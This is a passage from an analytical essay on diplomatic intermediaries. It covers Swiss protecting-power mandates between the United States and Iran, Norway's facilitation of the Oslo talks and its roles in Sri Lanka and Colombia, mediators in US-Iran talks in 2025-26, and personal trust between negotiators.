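Most of the work is consular. The Swiss embassy in Tehran handles Americans' passport applications and changes in civil status, and tries to help those in prison. Welti had 11 people for this. He handled anything between the two governments himself, and even typed the documents. He estimates the American mandate took a third of his time.

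A consular case can become a diplomatic one. If an American's arrest in Iran attracts enough attention in the United States, the US government comes under pressure to act, and the Swiss ambassador has to raise the case with the Iranian government.

Other mandates involve much less work. Mexico and Ecuador, for example, keep their own staff in each other's capitals, and Switzerland protects the offices where they work. Switzerland held eight mandates at the end of 2024:

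| Mandate | Since | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Iran in Egypt | 1979 | Currently inactive |
| United States in Iran | 1980 | Consular services and messages |
| Russia in Georgia, and Georgia in Russia | 2009 | Swiss protection for offices that each state staffs itself |
| Iran in Canada | 2019 | No consular services |
| Mexico in Ecuador, and Ecuador in Mexico | 2024 | Swiss protection for offices that each state staffs itself |
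| Ecuador in Venezuela | 2024 | Swiss protection for an office that Ecuador staffs itself |

The total was still eight in early 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Escalation of violence in Iran becomes test of character for Switzerland*.

### From 219 mandates to eight

Switzerland first acted as a protecting power in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, when it looked after the interests of Bavaria and Baden in France. Swissinfo's *What are Switzerland’s good offices good for?* gives the peak as 219 mandates for 35 states in 1943–44.

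A world war creates mandates quickly because each state may need a representative in every enemy capital. If five allies break off relations with four enemies, there are 20 hostile pairs. Each pair can need two mandates, so there may be 40 mandates and few countries outside the war to take them on.

From 1948 to 1973, the number of Swiss mandates varied between four and 24, peaking in 1973. It had fallen to six by 2013, and TagesWoche's *Adjusting to the changing face of conflicts* links the fall partly to the thaw in the Cold War. The number was seven around 2020, before disputes in Latin America brought it to eight.

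The decline is poor evidence that governments trust Switzerland less, because many mandates end when the two states reconcile. Switzerland represented the United States in Cuba from 1961 until the two countries restored relations in 2015. Its mandates to represent Iran and Saudi Arabia to each other ended in 2023 for the same reason, but it had no part in that reconciliation, which China mediated.

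### One message from Washington to Tehran

On 3 January 2020 an American strike in Baghdad killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Within hours the White House sent an encrypted fax to a machine in a sealed room of the Swiss embassy in Tehran, according to The Times of Israel's *Swiss back channel helped defuse US-Iran tensions after Soleimani strike*. The message was "Don't escalate", according to Widmer (2020) in *Wie die Schweiz zu Donald Trumps Briefträgerin wurde*. The Swiss ambassador, Markus Leitner, delivered it by hand early that morning to Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, who reacted angrily.

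Two days later Iran summoned the Swiss envoy, whose embassy had delivered the American warning, to protest about President Trump's threats on Twitter. Swissinfo's *How ‘messenger’ Switzerland deals with the US and Iran* reports that the Swiss foreign ministry confirmed the meeting but called its contents confidential.

Iran then fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, and Trump responded with sanctions instead of force. A senior American official quoted by The Washington Times (2020) said the Swiss had played a critical role in helping the two sides "avoid miscalculation". Widmer credits the Swiss with doing much to prevent a war. This claim is hard to establish, because most of the messages are secret and both governments may have had their own reasons to stop.

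Unlike Kydd's mediator, a messenger only has to be believed when he says the words are the other government's. Leitner did not have to convince Zarif that the Americans meant what they wrote. Switzerland's wish for peace does not make a Swiss ambassador's claim about whose words he is carrying less credible, unless it tempts him to improve the text.

Welti says such a channel must work at any hour and be completely confidential, and the messenger must relay messages faithfully. He thinks oral messages carry the most risk because the messenger could change them.

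Confidentiality makes the messenger less useful as a witness. Iran claimed to have given the United States 72 hours' notice of its drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024. Washington said it had heard through Switzerland only after the attack had begun. The Swiss presumably knew when their message had arrived, but Swissinfo's *Iran-Israel tensions* reports that the ministry refused to comment.

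### The American mandate in Iran

Switzerland began working for the United States in Iran before it had a mandate. In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy and took 66 people hostage. Widmer writes that the Swiss ambassador, Erik Lang, condemned the hostage-takers so sharply at a meeting of diplomats that some colleagues thought he had gone too far. His stance won the Americans' respect. When they asked Switzerland to take over some of their embassy's work informally, it agreed at once.

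Iran was warier. When Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, agreed to free 13 of the hostages, the Swiss offered a Swissair plane to fly them out, but Iran refused it, probably because it feared the Americans would hide special forces on board. In February and March 1980, Switzerland hosted secret meetings in Bern between American diplomats and two French lawyers acting for Iranian moderates. Swiss officials took the Americans through customs and checked them into a hotel under false names. The plan failed when Khomeini handed the decision about the hostages to Iran's parliament.

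The United States broke off relations in April and asked Switzerland to make its role official. Widmer dates the mandate from 24 April 1980, while the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Iran* gives 21 May. On 24 April the Americans launched a military rescue attempt, and eight of their soldiers died in the Iranian desert. The Iranian leader Abolhassan Bani-Sadr summoned Lang, who swore that nobody in Switzerland had known about it. Lang recalls that Bani-Sadr believed him. Lang then arranged the return of the soldiers' bodies.

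Iran chose Algeria to mediate the hostages' release, but Lang checked that all the hostages were on the plane on the last day, 20 January 1981. The Americans feared that Iran would keep some of them back, so the plane took off only after Lang had gone aboard and collected the signatures of all 52 who remained. Neither side had to trust his judgement, because the task only required him to count accurately and report the result honestly.

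Later prisoner exchanges needed more preparation. On 4 June 2020 a flight from Tehran brought a freed American to Zurich, and the United States released an Iranian in return. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Switzerland's good offices* (2020), Swiss diplomats had spent years building trust between the two sides, and had planned the handover so well that only a few details remained for the day itself. Switzerland had a smaller part in 2023, when Qatar mediated a deal between the two countries. Iran freed several Americans and regained access to $6 billion of its money, which passed through the Swiss National Bank.

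Switzerland charged the United States about 2 million Swiss francs a year for the mandate, according to a 2012 report from ETH Zurich. That is far too little to give the Swiss government much reason to please Washington. Iran might worry more about Ambassador Welti's twice-yearly trips to Washington for consultations.

### The 2003 message

A few weeks after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, Tim Guldimann, the Swiss ambassador in Tehran, sent Washington a fax on plain paper. PBS Frontline's *The "Grand Bargain" Fax* describes it as essentially a peace treaty between the United States and Iran. Iran would negotiate over its support for terrorism, its nuclear programme and its hostility to Israel. In return it wanted security guarantees, an end to sanctions and an American promise never to seek regime change in Iran.

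The United States did not reply to the offer. An official later told the *Financial Times* that the Bush administration had rebuked the Swiss foreign ministry because Guldimann had overstepped his mandate, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Iran's May 2003 Offer* (2006).

People still disagree about whose offer it was. The *Financial Times*, as quoted by American Thinker (2008), reported that it was said to come from a senior Iranian official whom the supreme leader had chosen to coordinate policy on the United States. An American official told the newspaper that the administration did not question the document's authenticity. But according to The Forward's *Book Reveals Details of Iran's Diplomatic Outreach to Israel*, Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, said that the offer seemed to reflect the envoy's views more than those of Iran's leaders. National Review reports that Zarif,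 then Iran's ambassador to the UN, privately denied that it had originated in Tehran.

The harshest critics call Guldimann a fraud. The Washington Examiner's *The Guldimann Memorandum* points out that American diplomats were already meeting Zarif, and treats Guldimann's ignorance of those meetings as proof that he was acting on his own. The argument is weak because governments often use several channels at once and don't tell each messenger about the others. Armitage was much better placed to judge, but he was defending a decision to ignore the offer. Zarif may have had his own reasons to disown a proposal that had failed.

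Most plausibly, Iranian officials helped write the document and Guldimann did more than carry it. The *Washington Post* reported that he had discussed the plan with Iran's ambassador to France. This interpretation would explain how American officials could accept the document as authentic and still complain about his role, but it doesn't settle how much of the text Iran's leaders had approved.

Even a small suspicion that a messenger adds things can make a surprising message much harder to believe. Suppose Washington thought there was a 10% chance that Iran's leaders would make a peace offer and, if they wouldn't, a 5% chance that the Swiss ambassador would turn an official's vague remarks into one. When an offer arrives, the probability that it is real is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%. If the chance of embellishment is 30%, the probability falls to 27%. For an unsurprising message,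 with a 90% chance that Iran would send it, the same 30% chance of embellishment leaves the probability at 97%. An ambassador's reputation for adding nothing therefore matters most when the message is surprising, such as a peace offer from an enemy.

Washington could have checked whether the offer was real. According to the Washington Examiner, its envoy Zalmay Khalilzad had met Zarif the day before Guldimann delivered the document. Khalilzad could have asked him about it at another meeting, and Washington would probably have tried this if it had wanted the offer to be real.

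Guldimann described the job to Swissinfo in early 2026 in looser terms than Welti's. He said that when Iran wants to tell the United States something, it gives the Swiss embassy a written message, which the embassy reads and forwards, "with a comment if necessary". A comment can help the recipient, as long as nobody could mistake it for part of the message.

### What the two governments rely on

Under its policy of armed neutrality, Switzerland keeps an army to defend itself but stays out of wars and military alliances, so it has no ally to help win a war. It also has less at stake in the dispute between the United States and Iran than the countries around the Gulf do. Cyrus Schayegh, a historian in Geneva, notes that Switzerland is not a major economic player in the areas that interest Iran. This limits its influence, but also leaves it little to gain by altering the messages it carries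 between the two countries.

Routine work probably helps too. The Swiss deal with Iranian officials over passports and prisoners in quiet years as well as in crises, so the American and Iranian governments can see how the Swiss behave when little is at stake. Iran also benefits because Switzerland represents it in Canada.

Switzerland has a selfish reason to do the job well. Welti recalls that other countries resented its neutrality after the Second World War, and says good offices let it show that "we're not just profiteers". The work also gives it access to decision-makers in Washington and Moscow. Like Kydd's mediator with a career to protect, the Swiss government would gain very little by falsifying one message and could lose a role it has built up since 1870. The incentive is weaker for an individual ambassador, who may have only a few years in Tehran and one chance to help end a conflict.

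However, a protecting power does not have to be neutral. Iran chose Algeria as its own protecting power in the United States in 1980 and later replaced it with Pakistan. Neither country has Switzerland's tradition of neutrality.

### Russia's refusal

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Switzerland adopted nearly all of the European Union's sanctions. By August it had also worked out a mandate to represent Ukraine in Russia. According to Swissinfo's *Russia rejects protecting power mandate agreed by Switzerland and Ukraine*, the main aim was consular help for Ukrainians living in Russia.

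Russia refused on 11 August. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Ivan Nechayev, said Switzerland had "lost its status of a neutral state" by joining illegal sanctions. RFE/RL reports that he also ruled out Swiss representation of Russia in Ukraine.

Nechayev's explanation suggests that Russia had trusted Switzerland because it was neutral, and that the sanctions had destroyed that neutrality. But Russia did not apply the same reasoning to Georgia. A Swiss government brochure from July 2025 still lists the mandates under which Switzerland represents Russia in Georgia and Georgia in Russia. Iran's conduct also counts against the explanation. Switzerland adopted UN sanctions against Iran in 2010 and went further in 2011 and 2012, but Iran still accepted it as America's representative.

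The mandate's benefit to the host state may explain more. The Georgian arrangement was already running and gave Russia an office in a country with which it had no diplomatic relations. The Ukrainian one would mainly have benefited Ukraine's citizens, and refusing it let Russia punish Switzerland for the sanctions. If so, Switzerland's loss of neutrality gave Russia a respectable reason to refuse something it did not much want.

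Still, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told Swissinfo that the sanctions may have made Iran more afraid that Switzerland would freeze its money. In Switzerland, a campaign group responded to the sanctions by proposing to write perpetual armed neutrality into the constitution.

### The war of 2026

Switzerland hosted two rounds of talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva in February 2026, with Oman as mediator. The talks failed, and the war began on 28 February. Swissinfo's *Swiss embassy in Iran remains operational but with reduced staff* reports that the number of staff at the embassy in Tehran had just fallen from 14 to 10. The ministry said the channel was active in both directions but would not say whether anyone was using it.

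On 11 March Switzerland closed the embassy, and the ambassador and the last five Swiss staff left Iran by land. The ministry promised to keep a line of communication open between the two governments. According to TASR's *Švajčiarsko zatvára ambasádu v Teheráne*, Swiss diplomats said they could carry out the mandate from any location. They can relay messages from Bern, but they have to be in Iran to visit an American in prison there. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that a team of four returned to Tehran in April after Switzerland consulted both governments.

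Swissinfo's *Debate flares over Swiss protecting power mandate in Iran* describes an argument that the war also started in the Swiss parliament. Gerhard Pfister of the Centre Party called good offices "very bad services to the Iranian people" and considered the mandate superfluous. Franziska Roth, a Social Democrat, wanted to give it up because she thought it had made Switzerland too soft on the Iranian government, and said Switzerland had avoided adopting some European sanctions for the mandate's sake. Elisabeth Schneider-Schneiter, also of the Centre Party, wanted Switzerland to use its position to calm the conflict. Roland Rino Büchel of the Swiss People's Party thought people exaggerated the mandate's importance, since most of the work was consular, but he saw no point in closing the channel.

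Roth's objection is the most serious of these, because it implies that Switzerland gives up its freedom to criticise in exchange for the mandate. Guldimann accepts that this would be wrong. Asked whether Switzerland should list Iran's Revolutionary Guard as a terrorist organisation, he said it should if it thought the listing correct, even if that meant losing the mandate. Switzerland did speak out against the other side when the war began, saying it was "deeply alarmed" by the American and Israeli attacks.

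Welti (2026), in *Switzerland's former ambassador to Iran*, argued in April that Switzerland would be a better go-between than Pakistan, which had bombed Iranian territory in 2024 and helped the Afghan Taliban against American troops. Welti is hardly a neutral judge of Swiss diplomacy, and his argument weakened on 17 June, when the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that Pakistan's prime minister had mediated.

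Switzerland then provided the venue for talks on carrying it out, at the Bürgenstock resort. The two sides called off a meeting planned for 19 June but began talks there two days later, with Pakistani and Qatari mediators present, according to Global Times' *US, Iran start talks at Buergenstock resort in Switzerland* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry described its contribution as a "discreet and reliable setting", according to Erkul Dayanc's *Switzerland says it’s facilitating US-Iran talks in ‘discreet, reliable’ setting* (2026). The first round ended on 22 June with plans for technical talks, but without agreement on Iran's nuclear programme or the Strait of Hormuz.

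Daniel Möckli, who heads the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, had described Switzerland's reduced role in March, in Swissinfo's *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting adversaries is changing*. He called the Swiss channel "one of the many channels" between the United States and Iran and thought it might have lost some of its earlier momentum. He stressed, however, that outsiders could not tell how much the two governments were using it. He thought Switzerland still had considerable trust in the region, but said that mediators now rarely handle such negotiations alone.

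## Small states as discreet facilitators

Swiss ambassadors in Tehran try to pass on messages without adding anything. The Norwegians who brought Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) together in 1993 took a more active role. They provided plane tickets and dinners, encouraged both sides, and eventually advised them on when to give way. Norway could not force either side to do anything, but within eight months the two sides had agreed on a first stage of Palestinian self-rule.

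The PLO had wanted Norway's help for years. *Norway's Role in the Middle East Peace Talks* (Waage, 2005), by a historian who studied the talks for the Norwegian foreign ministry, traces the idea to PLO chairman Yasser Arafat in 1979. Norway had been slow even to open contacts with the PLO, but it was an American ally and one of Israel's best friends in Europe. These ties attracted Arafat because he wanted to reach both countries. In 1989 he asked Norway to propose direct talks to Israel, which showed little interest.

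By late 1992 Israel had more reason to negotiate with the PLO. The official talks in Washington, which excluded the PLO, had stalled. The PLO had lost money and political support because it seemed to have backed Iraq in the Gulf War. Shimon Peres, foreign minister in Israel's new Labor government, thought the weakened PLO would make a deal, and his deputy, Yossi Beilin, accepted a Norwegian offer to host secret talks.

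### Professors before officials

The first meeting took place in a small Norwegian town on 20 January 1993. The official host was Fafo, a research institute run by Terje Rød-Larsen, whose wife, Mona Juul, worked in the Norwegian foreign minister's office. Israel sent two academics with no government position. The PLO sent a senior official, Ahmed Qurei, known as Abu Ala, and two aides. Beilin told Peres and the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, only after the first round.

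If a journalist had discovered the meeting, Israel could have called it an academic seminar. Suppose an agreement would be worth 100 to Israel, and the talks have a 10% chance of producing one and a 30% chance of leaking. Israel loses 40 from a leak if it has sent officials, but only 5 if it has sent professors. The expected value of official talks is then 0.1 × 100 − 0.3 × 40 = −2, and that of unofficial talks is 0.1 × 100 − 0.3 × 5 = 8.5. Israel therefore gains by sending professors, but would rather have no talks than send officials.

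The rules of the talks protected the negotiators in a similar way. Everything was secret, either side could withdraw any position it had put forward, and nobody was to dwell on past grievances. The Norwegians booked the flights and hotels, paid the bills and stayed out of the room. They chose isolated places where the negotiators had to eat, walk and spend most of their time together.

By March the two teams had a joint draft, the Sarpsborg document. Israel would leave Gaza, Palestinians would gradually take over powers in the West Bank, and foreign governments would pay for a large aid programme. The draft postponed the hardest questions, including Jerusalem and the refugees.

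Deniability also created a problem for the Palestinians, who could not tell what an Israeli concession was worth because they did not know whether Peres and Rabin had even heard of the talks. Rød-Larsen flew to Israel and came back with assurances, but in early May Abu Ala said that the PLO would leave unless Israel sent officials. That month Israel sent Uri Savir, the top civil servant in its foreign ministry. In the example, if the draft had raised the chance of agreement to 30%, official talks would now be worth 18 to Israel.

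### Messages between Tunis and Jerusalem

The terms became harder once officials joined the talks. An Israeli lawyer, Yoel Singer, wrote a new draft that removed international arbitration, a trusteeship for Gaza and any Palestinian self-rule in East Jerusalem. In July the PLO answered with 26 demands, and the channel nearly collapsed.

Norway's new foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, went to see Arafat at the PLO's headquarters in Tunis on 13 July. The Israelis had suggested questions for him to ask and told him what they would not accept. Arafat wanted a corridor between Gaza and the West Bank outside Israeli control. Holst said Israel would never agree, and proposed the much vaguer term "safe passage". He then wrote to Peres that Arafat would probably accept it, and sent Rød-Larsen and Juul to Jerusalem to answer questions in person.

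Holst's reports were useful to Israel but too optimistic. After a second meeting, he led the Israelis to expect that Arafat would compromise at the next round. The Palestinians held out on most issues, which surprised the Israelis. Savir then offered what the PLO wanted most, mutual recognition, but only if it accepted Israel's latest draft.

The two sides settled the last points on 18 August in eight hours of telephone calls between Stockholm, where Peres was on an official visit, and Tunis. Holst, with the Israelis beside him, spoke to Arafat on their behalf. Arafat was unhappy about negotiating legal details by phone in his imperfect English. Negotiators initialled the agreement in Oslo two days later, in the middle of the night, and Israel and the PLO signed it in Washington on 13 September.

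Norway also received promises that the two sides would not make to each other. Israel wanted the PLO to speak for all Palestinians in the occupied territories when it renounced violence. Arafat would not do that in his letter to Rabin, but he promised Holst in a separate letter that the PLO would call on them to reject violence. Peres secretly wrote to Holst that Palestinian institutions in Jerusalem could stay open. Arafat revealed this letter in a 1994 speech, which embarrassed the Israeli government.

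### Waage's objection and the replies

Waage argues that Israel accepted Norway because it worked within Israel's limits. Norway had nothing to offer Israel or threaten it with, but it could promise the PLO aid and warn that this was the last chance of a deal. It therefore put pressure on the PLO, even though it did not necessarily agree with Israel. In her view, a powerless facilitator can achieve "no more than the strongest party will allow".

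She also thinks the equal treatment in Norway was misleading. Both delegations had the same cars, hotel rooms and speaking time, which made the Palestinians feel like equals when they were not. She believes only a superpower or the international community could have imposed a fairer agreement.

The July meetings support much of this. Holst told Peres where Arafat might give way, and Waage found no sign that Norway told the PLO where Israel might. But she slightly overstates the case when she says there is no evidence that the Norwegians tried to make Israel see the Palestinian point of view. By her own account, Holst warned Peres that Arafat could not win support for an agreement that left out the West Bank town of Jericho. Rabin had opposed including Jericho, but it was in the final agreement.

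Her preferred alternative also looks doubtful. The United States had the power Norway lacked, but its talks in Washington were stuck, and it was also close to Israel. She concedes that Norway probably could not have played any part on other terms, and that the PLO accepted those terms too.

Jan Egeland, the deputy foreign minister who supported the early rounds, told Waage that Norway's task had been to get a reluctant Israel to negotiate with "overeager" Palestinians. He also thought an imperfect peace was better than a perfect war. The World (2016) summarises his argument that a small country working quietly can sometimes do better than a great power using its muscle. Rød-Larsen and Juul publicly attacked Waage's conclusions, and Rød-Larsen said she had misquoted him and had no solid sources.

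The lack of sources was partly Norway's fault. In *Postscript to Oslo* (2008), Waage describes finding no papers on the secret talks of January to September 1993 in the foreign ministry's archive. She knew that papers existed because Israeli memoirs quoted Holst's letters. In 2006 Rød-Larsen wrote to the head of Norway's national archives that his papers were private. He explained that Fafo had organised the talks partly because both sides wanted to "avoid the reporting and filing routines which civil servants are bound by". The ministry first demanded that former officials return their papers, but in January 2007 it declared the case closed.

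Rød-Larsen had a point, because a government can leak an official file and a court can demand one. But the secrecy that protected the negotiators in 1993 also shielded the facilitators for three decades, because the lack of records made it hard for anyone to check how Norway had treated the two sides.

NRK's *Professor får sjå dokument frå Rød-Larsens kjellarbod* (2026) reports that in 2026 police found boxes of papers in Rød-Larsen and Juul's cellar while investigating the couple's connections to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. *Rød-Larsen og Juuls private Oslo-arkiv er offentliggjort* (Batalden and Möhring, 2026) describes the release of several thousand pages on 5 November. According to Nasjonalarkivet's *Arkivene etter Oslo-prosessen*, the online collection combines foreign ministry documents with Rød-Larsen's own and leaves out a small amount for privacy and copyright reasons.

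Waage was right that Rød-Larsen had kept papers from the talks. In 2008 she also predicted that the missing files would show even more clearly that Norway had acted as Israel's "helpful errand boy", which historians can now test. UA.News' *Norway releases thousands of pages on Oslo negotiations*, citing a Jerusalem Post article, describes one early find, an unsigned text from 16 August 1993. It suggested that the two sides jointly condemn future terrorism instead of trying to agree about the past. Because the text is unsigned, it is weak evidence of whose side Norway was on.

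### Facilitator and ceasefire monitor in Sri Lanka

Norway's success in 1993 led to requests for help in many other conflicts, including Sri Lanka's civil war between the government and the Tamil Tigers, who wanted a separate state. Norway helped arrange a ceasefire in February 2002 and then led the Nordic mission that monitored it. Jeganaathan points out in *Norway In Sri Lanka* that Norway was also a humanitarian and development donor.

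These jobs conflicted. If the monitors found that the Tigers had recruited children, they had to say so, while Norwegian diplomats needed the Tigers to keep talking. A harsh ruling could drive the Tigers from the talks, but the government would see a mild one as a favour to keep them there. Even if the monitors ignored the talks completely, neither side could be sure that they had.

Both sides accused Norway of bias. Sinhalese nationalists thought it treated terrorists as the government's equals. The monitors attributed most ceasefire violations to the Tigers. In 2006, after the EU had listed the Tigers as terrorists, the group demanded that monitors from EU countries leave. The government withdrew from the ceasefire in January 2008 and destroyed the Tigers in May 2009, in an offensive that also killed a very large number of civilians.

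Norway's aid agency, Norad, commissioned the evaluation *Pawns of Peace* (2011) from CMI, a Norwegian research institute, and the School of Oriental and African Studies in London. The team searched the Norwegian ministry's archives and interviewed people involved, according to CMI's summary, *Pawns of peace*. Norad's *Could Norway have stopped the war in Sri Lanka?* acknowledges that the team could not interview the Sri Lankan government. The team therefore relied partly on press reports and earlier research, and the evidence is better on what Norway did than on what the Sri Lankan government thought of it.

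The evaluation blamed everyone involved and found that Norway should have left earlier and that the failed process had made peace harder to reach. These findings appear in a hostile article by TamilNet, a pro-Tamil news site, which Sri Lanka Brief reprinted as *Norway ‘LLRC’ distributes blame, washes hands of victims after ‘victory’*. TamilNet thought Norway's worst failure was not warning the world of what the site calls genocide. Groundviews (2011), a Sri Lankan site, published the criticism that the study relied on Western "liberal peace" assumptions to interpret the war.

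TamilNet's complaint exposes a weakness in discreet facilitation. A facilitator that stays quiet to keep both sides talking gains little from its silence once one side has decided to win by force. The ICRC faces the same problem when a government shuts it out of its prisons, but it can hope to return, whereas by 2009 Norway had no second party left to bring to talks.

### Several guarantors in Colombia

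Colombia's government and the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla group, chose Norway and Cuba as guarantors for the talks they opened in 2012. Venezuela and Chile also supported the process. The guarantors attended the talks and helped in crises, but the two sides negotiated directly.

The FARC was close to the governments of Venezuela and communist Cuba, while the Colombian government was more comfortable with Chile, which then had a conservative president. Each side had a friendly country in the process that would probably notice if the other outsiders treated it unfairly, so neither had to believe that all of them were impartial. Norway had no such partner in the Oslo talks, though the PLO might have benefited from one.

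The jobs of facilitator and monitor were also more separate in Colombia than in Sri Lanka. The UN monitored the ceasefire together with the government and the FARC, so Norway did not have to rule on violations. When voters narrowly rejected the first agreement in October 2016, the two sides revised it and signed a new version within two months. The FARC handed its weapons to the UN in 2017.

Most of the former fighters have kept to the agreement, although some returned to arms and other groups are still fighting. Having several guarantors may have helped, but conditions were also better than in Sri Lanka. The army had weakened the FARC without destroying it, so both sides had reason to negotiate, whereas Sri Lanka's government came to believe it could win outright.

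### Between Washington and Tehran

In 2025 and 2026 the United States and Iran relied on several countries at once, none of them neutral in the Swiss sense.

| When | Go-between | What it carried or arranged |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | United Arab Emirates, then Oman | President Trump's letter to Iran's supreme leader, and Iran's reply |
| April–May 2025 | Oman | Proposals in five rounds of nuclear talks |
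| June 2025 | Qatar | Help in persuading Iran to accept a ceasefire |
| February 2026 | Oman, with Switzerland as host | Two rounds of talks in Geneva |
| June 2026 | Pakistan | The memorandum to end the war |
| 21–22 June 2026 | Pakistan and Qatar, with Switzerland as host | Talks on carrying out the memorandum |

Oman lies across the Strait of Hormuz from Iran and lets American forces use its bases. Qatar hosts the largest American base in the region and shares a huge gas field with Iran. Pakistan borders Iran and represents Iranian interests in Washington, but is also a longstanding American partner and has had a defence pact with Saudi Arabia since September 2025. All three could reach both the American and Iranian governments and had their own reasons to want the fighting to stop.

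Those interests can also stop a state from mediating. Iran fired missiles and drones at Qatar, Oman and Saudi Arabia after the American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026. Swissinfo reports that Qatar's foreign minister said his country would not mediate while it was under attack.

Pakistan filled the gap. Its prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, signed the June memorandum along with the two presidents, according to Sio's *Qatar welcomes US-Iran agreement, hails talks as path to regional stability* (2026). Pakistan Today's *US-Iran memorandum outlines terms to end war* (2026) had reported that a ceremony was expected in Switzerland, but the presidents signed remotely. An Iranian spokesman then said the Swiss meeting was no longer needed, according to Kurdistan24's *İsviçre Dışişleri* (2026).

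The White House did not publish the text at first, but an American official read it aloud to reporters, and Brennan, El-Bawab and Shalvey (2026) transcribed most of it in *Iran live updates*. The United States, Iran and their allies would stop fighting on all fronts, including Lebanon. The United States would lift its naval blockade within 30 days. Iran would let commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz free of charge for 60 days and discuss the strait's future administration with Oman. A final deal would be due within 60 days unless both sides agreed to extend the deadline. In that deal, the United States would end sanctions on an agreed schedule and work with regional partners on a plan worth at least $300 billion to rebuild Iran.

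The Bulgarian site 19min adds that Iran repeated its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The two sides had yet to agree on what would happen to Iran's enriched uranium, but Iran would at least have to dilute it under IAEA supervision. The memorandum did not settle the nuclear dispute, much as the Oslo agreement had postponed the question of Jerusalem.

Both governments needed to defend the memorandum at home. Iran's chief negotiator called it proof of American failure. *Tehran's familiar battle lines return over deal with US* (Turani, 2026) reports that crowds in two Iranian cities chanted death threats against the negotiator and the foreign minister. A message attributed to Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, said that he had authorised the agreement despite reservations in principle. Khamenei could blame the negotiators if the deal failed, but he had less deniability than Israel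 had in early 1993, because everyone knew he had approved the talks.

The 60 days ran out in mid-August. By mid-November there was no final deal, and Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites. Pakistan had helped produce a text that both presidents would sign, but it could not make them agree on the questions they had left open.

### The strike on Doha

A host's territory can also become a target. On 9 September 2025 Israel bombed a building in Doha, Qatar's capital, where Hamas's negotiators were discussing an American proposal for a ceasefire in Gaza. The senior negotiators survived, but the strike killed five other people connected with Hamas and a Qatari security officer. Iran had fired missiles at the American base in Qatar that June, so Israel and Iran, the two sides in the region's main conflict, had both attacked the same mediator's territory within three months.

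A mediator has to know where the negotiators are, and an enemy that wants to kill them may want the same information. Hosting an American base did not protect Qatar from Israel's attack, even though Israel depends heavily on American support. The attack gave other governments a reason to hesitate before hosting armed groups, and those groups a reason to send less senior negotiators.

Yet Qatar was soon mediating again. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, apologised to Qatar on 29 September, in a call from the White House. Two days later Trump promised to treat an attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States. In October Qatar helped arrange the ceasefire in Gaza. Israel, Hamas and the United States still needed an intermediary, and few others could talk to Hamas's leaders.

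### Weakness, access or usefulness

Israel probably found Norway easier to accept because Norway was weak. Israel removed arbitration and a trusteeship from the Sarpsborg draft because it did not want outsiders to have authority over the occupied territories, and Norway had no such authority. But a go-between does not have to be weak. Pakistan, which has also served as one, has nuclear weapons and one of the world's largest armies.

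Access to the stronger side better explains why the weaker side agrees. Arafat wanted Norway because of its ties to Israel and Washington, and Iran could use Qatar and Pakistan to reach Trump. Relying on a mediator with such ties carries a risk for the weaker side. By Kydd's reasoning, a mediator close to Israel would have struggled to convince Arafat that Israel would offer no more, and Holst's advice to give way did make the Palestinians suspect him of siding with Israel.

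The timing of Israel's decision suggests that it accepted Norway's help because that help had become useful. Israel ignored Norway's offer in 1989 and accepted it in 1992. Norway was just as weak and friendly in both years, but by 1992 a new Israeli government saw a chance of a good deal with a weakened PLO. Sri Lanka's government dropped Norway once it thought it could win the war, and nothing about Norway's standing or skill could have made Norway useful again.

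## Personal rapport and the reputation of individual negotiators

The Norwegians who hosted the Oslo talks hoped that shared meals and long evenings would help the two delegations trust each other. Personal trust can rest on at least three things. One is an impression, formed in person, that someone is sincere. Another is the reputation a negotiator brings from earlier work. A third is a tie between two people, such as a long working partnership or membership of the same community, that gives each something to lose by betraying the other.

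A negotiator can have rapport, a reputation, or something to lose by lying without having the other two. A president may find a stranger sincere after an hour, even though the stranger has no reputation with him and nothing to lose by lying. Two negotiators who have dealt with each other for ten years may keep their promises without much liking each other.

### What leaders think they learn in person

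In *Roundtable XI-4*, Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019) debate Nicholas Wheeler's book *Trusting Enemies*, about how leaders of hostile states come to trust each other. Jervis notes that every negotiator he has talked to stressed personal relations with the other side, but that most academic theories ignore these relations. Many theorists dismiss what leaders tell each other as cheap talk and look instead for costly signals, such as a troop withdrawal that an aggressor would be reluctant to make.

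Leaders seem to use both kinds of evidence. Hall and Yarhi-Milo argue in *The Personal Touch* that leaders rely to an important extent on their personal impressions of other leaders and treat these as credible signs of sincerity. Yarhi-Milo's later research found that leaders often ignore their own experts' assessments, according to the Princeton Alumni Weekly. This shows that impressions influence policy, but they could do so even if they were usually wrong.

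The political scientist Marcus Holmes thinks there is a biological reason to take impressions formed in person seriously. *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (Holmes, 2013) draws on research into mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same thing. According to a review by de Posch (2018), Holmes's later book argues that a similar system in people intuitively simulates the intentions of whoever they are facing. Researchers first found mirror neurons in monkeys and disagree about how much the cells explain in humans. Even if Holmes is right about the brain, sensing that someone is about to reach for a cup is much easier than sensing whether they will keep a treaty for five years.

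Wong (2016) extends the argument from leaders to working diplomats. Diplomats who meet regularly can convey their own intentions, and by extension their governments', more fully than they could through impersonal channels. But a diplomat can't reveal a plan that his government has kept from him.

### Wheeler's bonds between leaders

Wheeler distinguishes "calculative trust", in which a leader weighs the risk that his counterpart will let him down, from "bonding trust", in which he stops calculating that risk. A bond can begin to form only if both leaders accept that the other may be acting out of fear, perhaps fear that their own side has caused. Each must also see signs, face to face, that the other is trustworthy.

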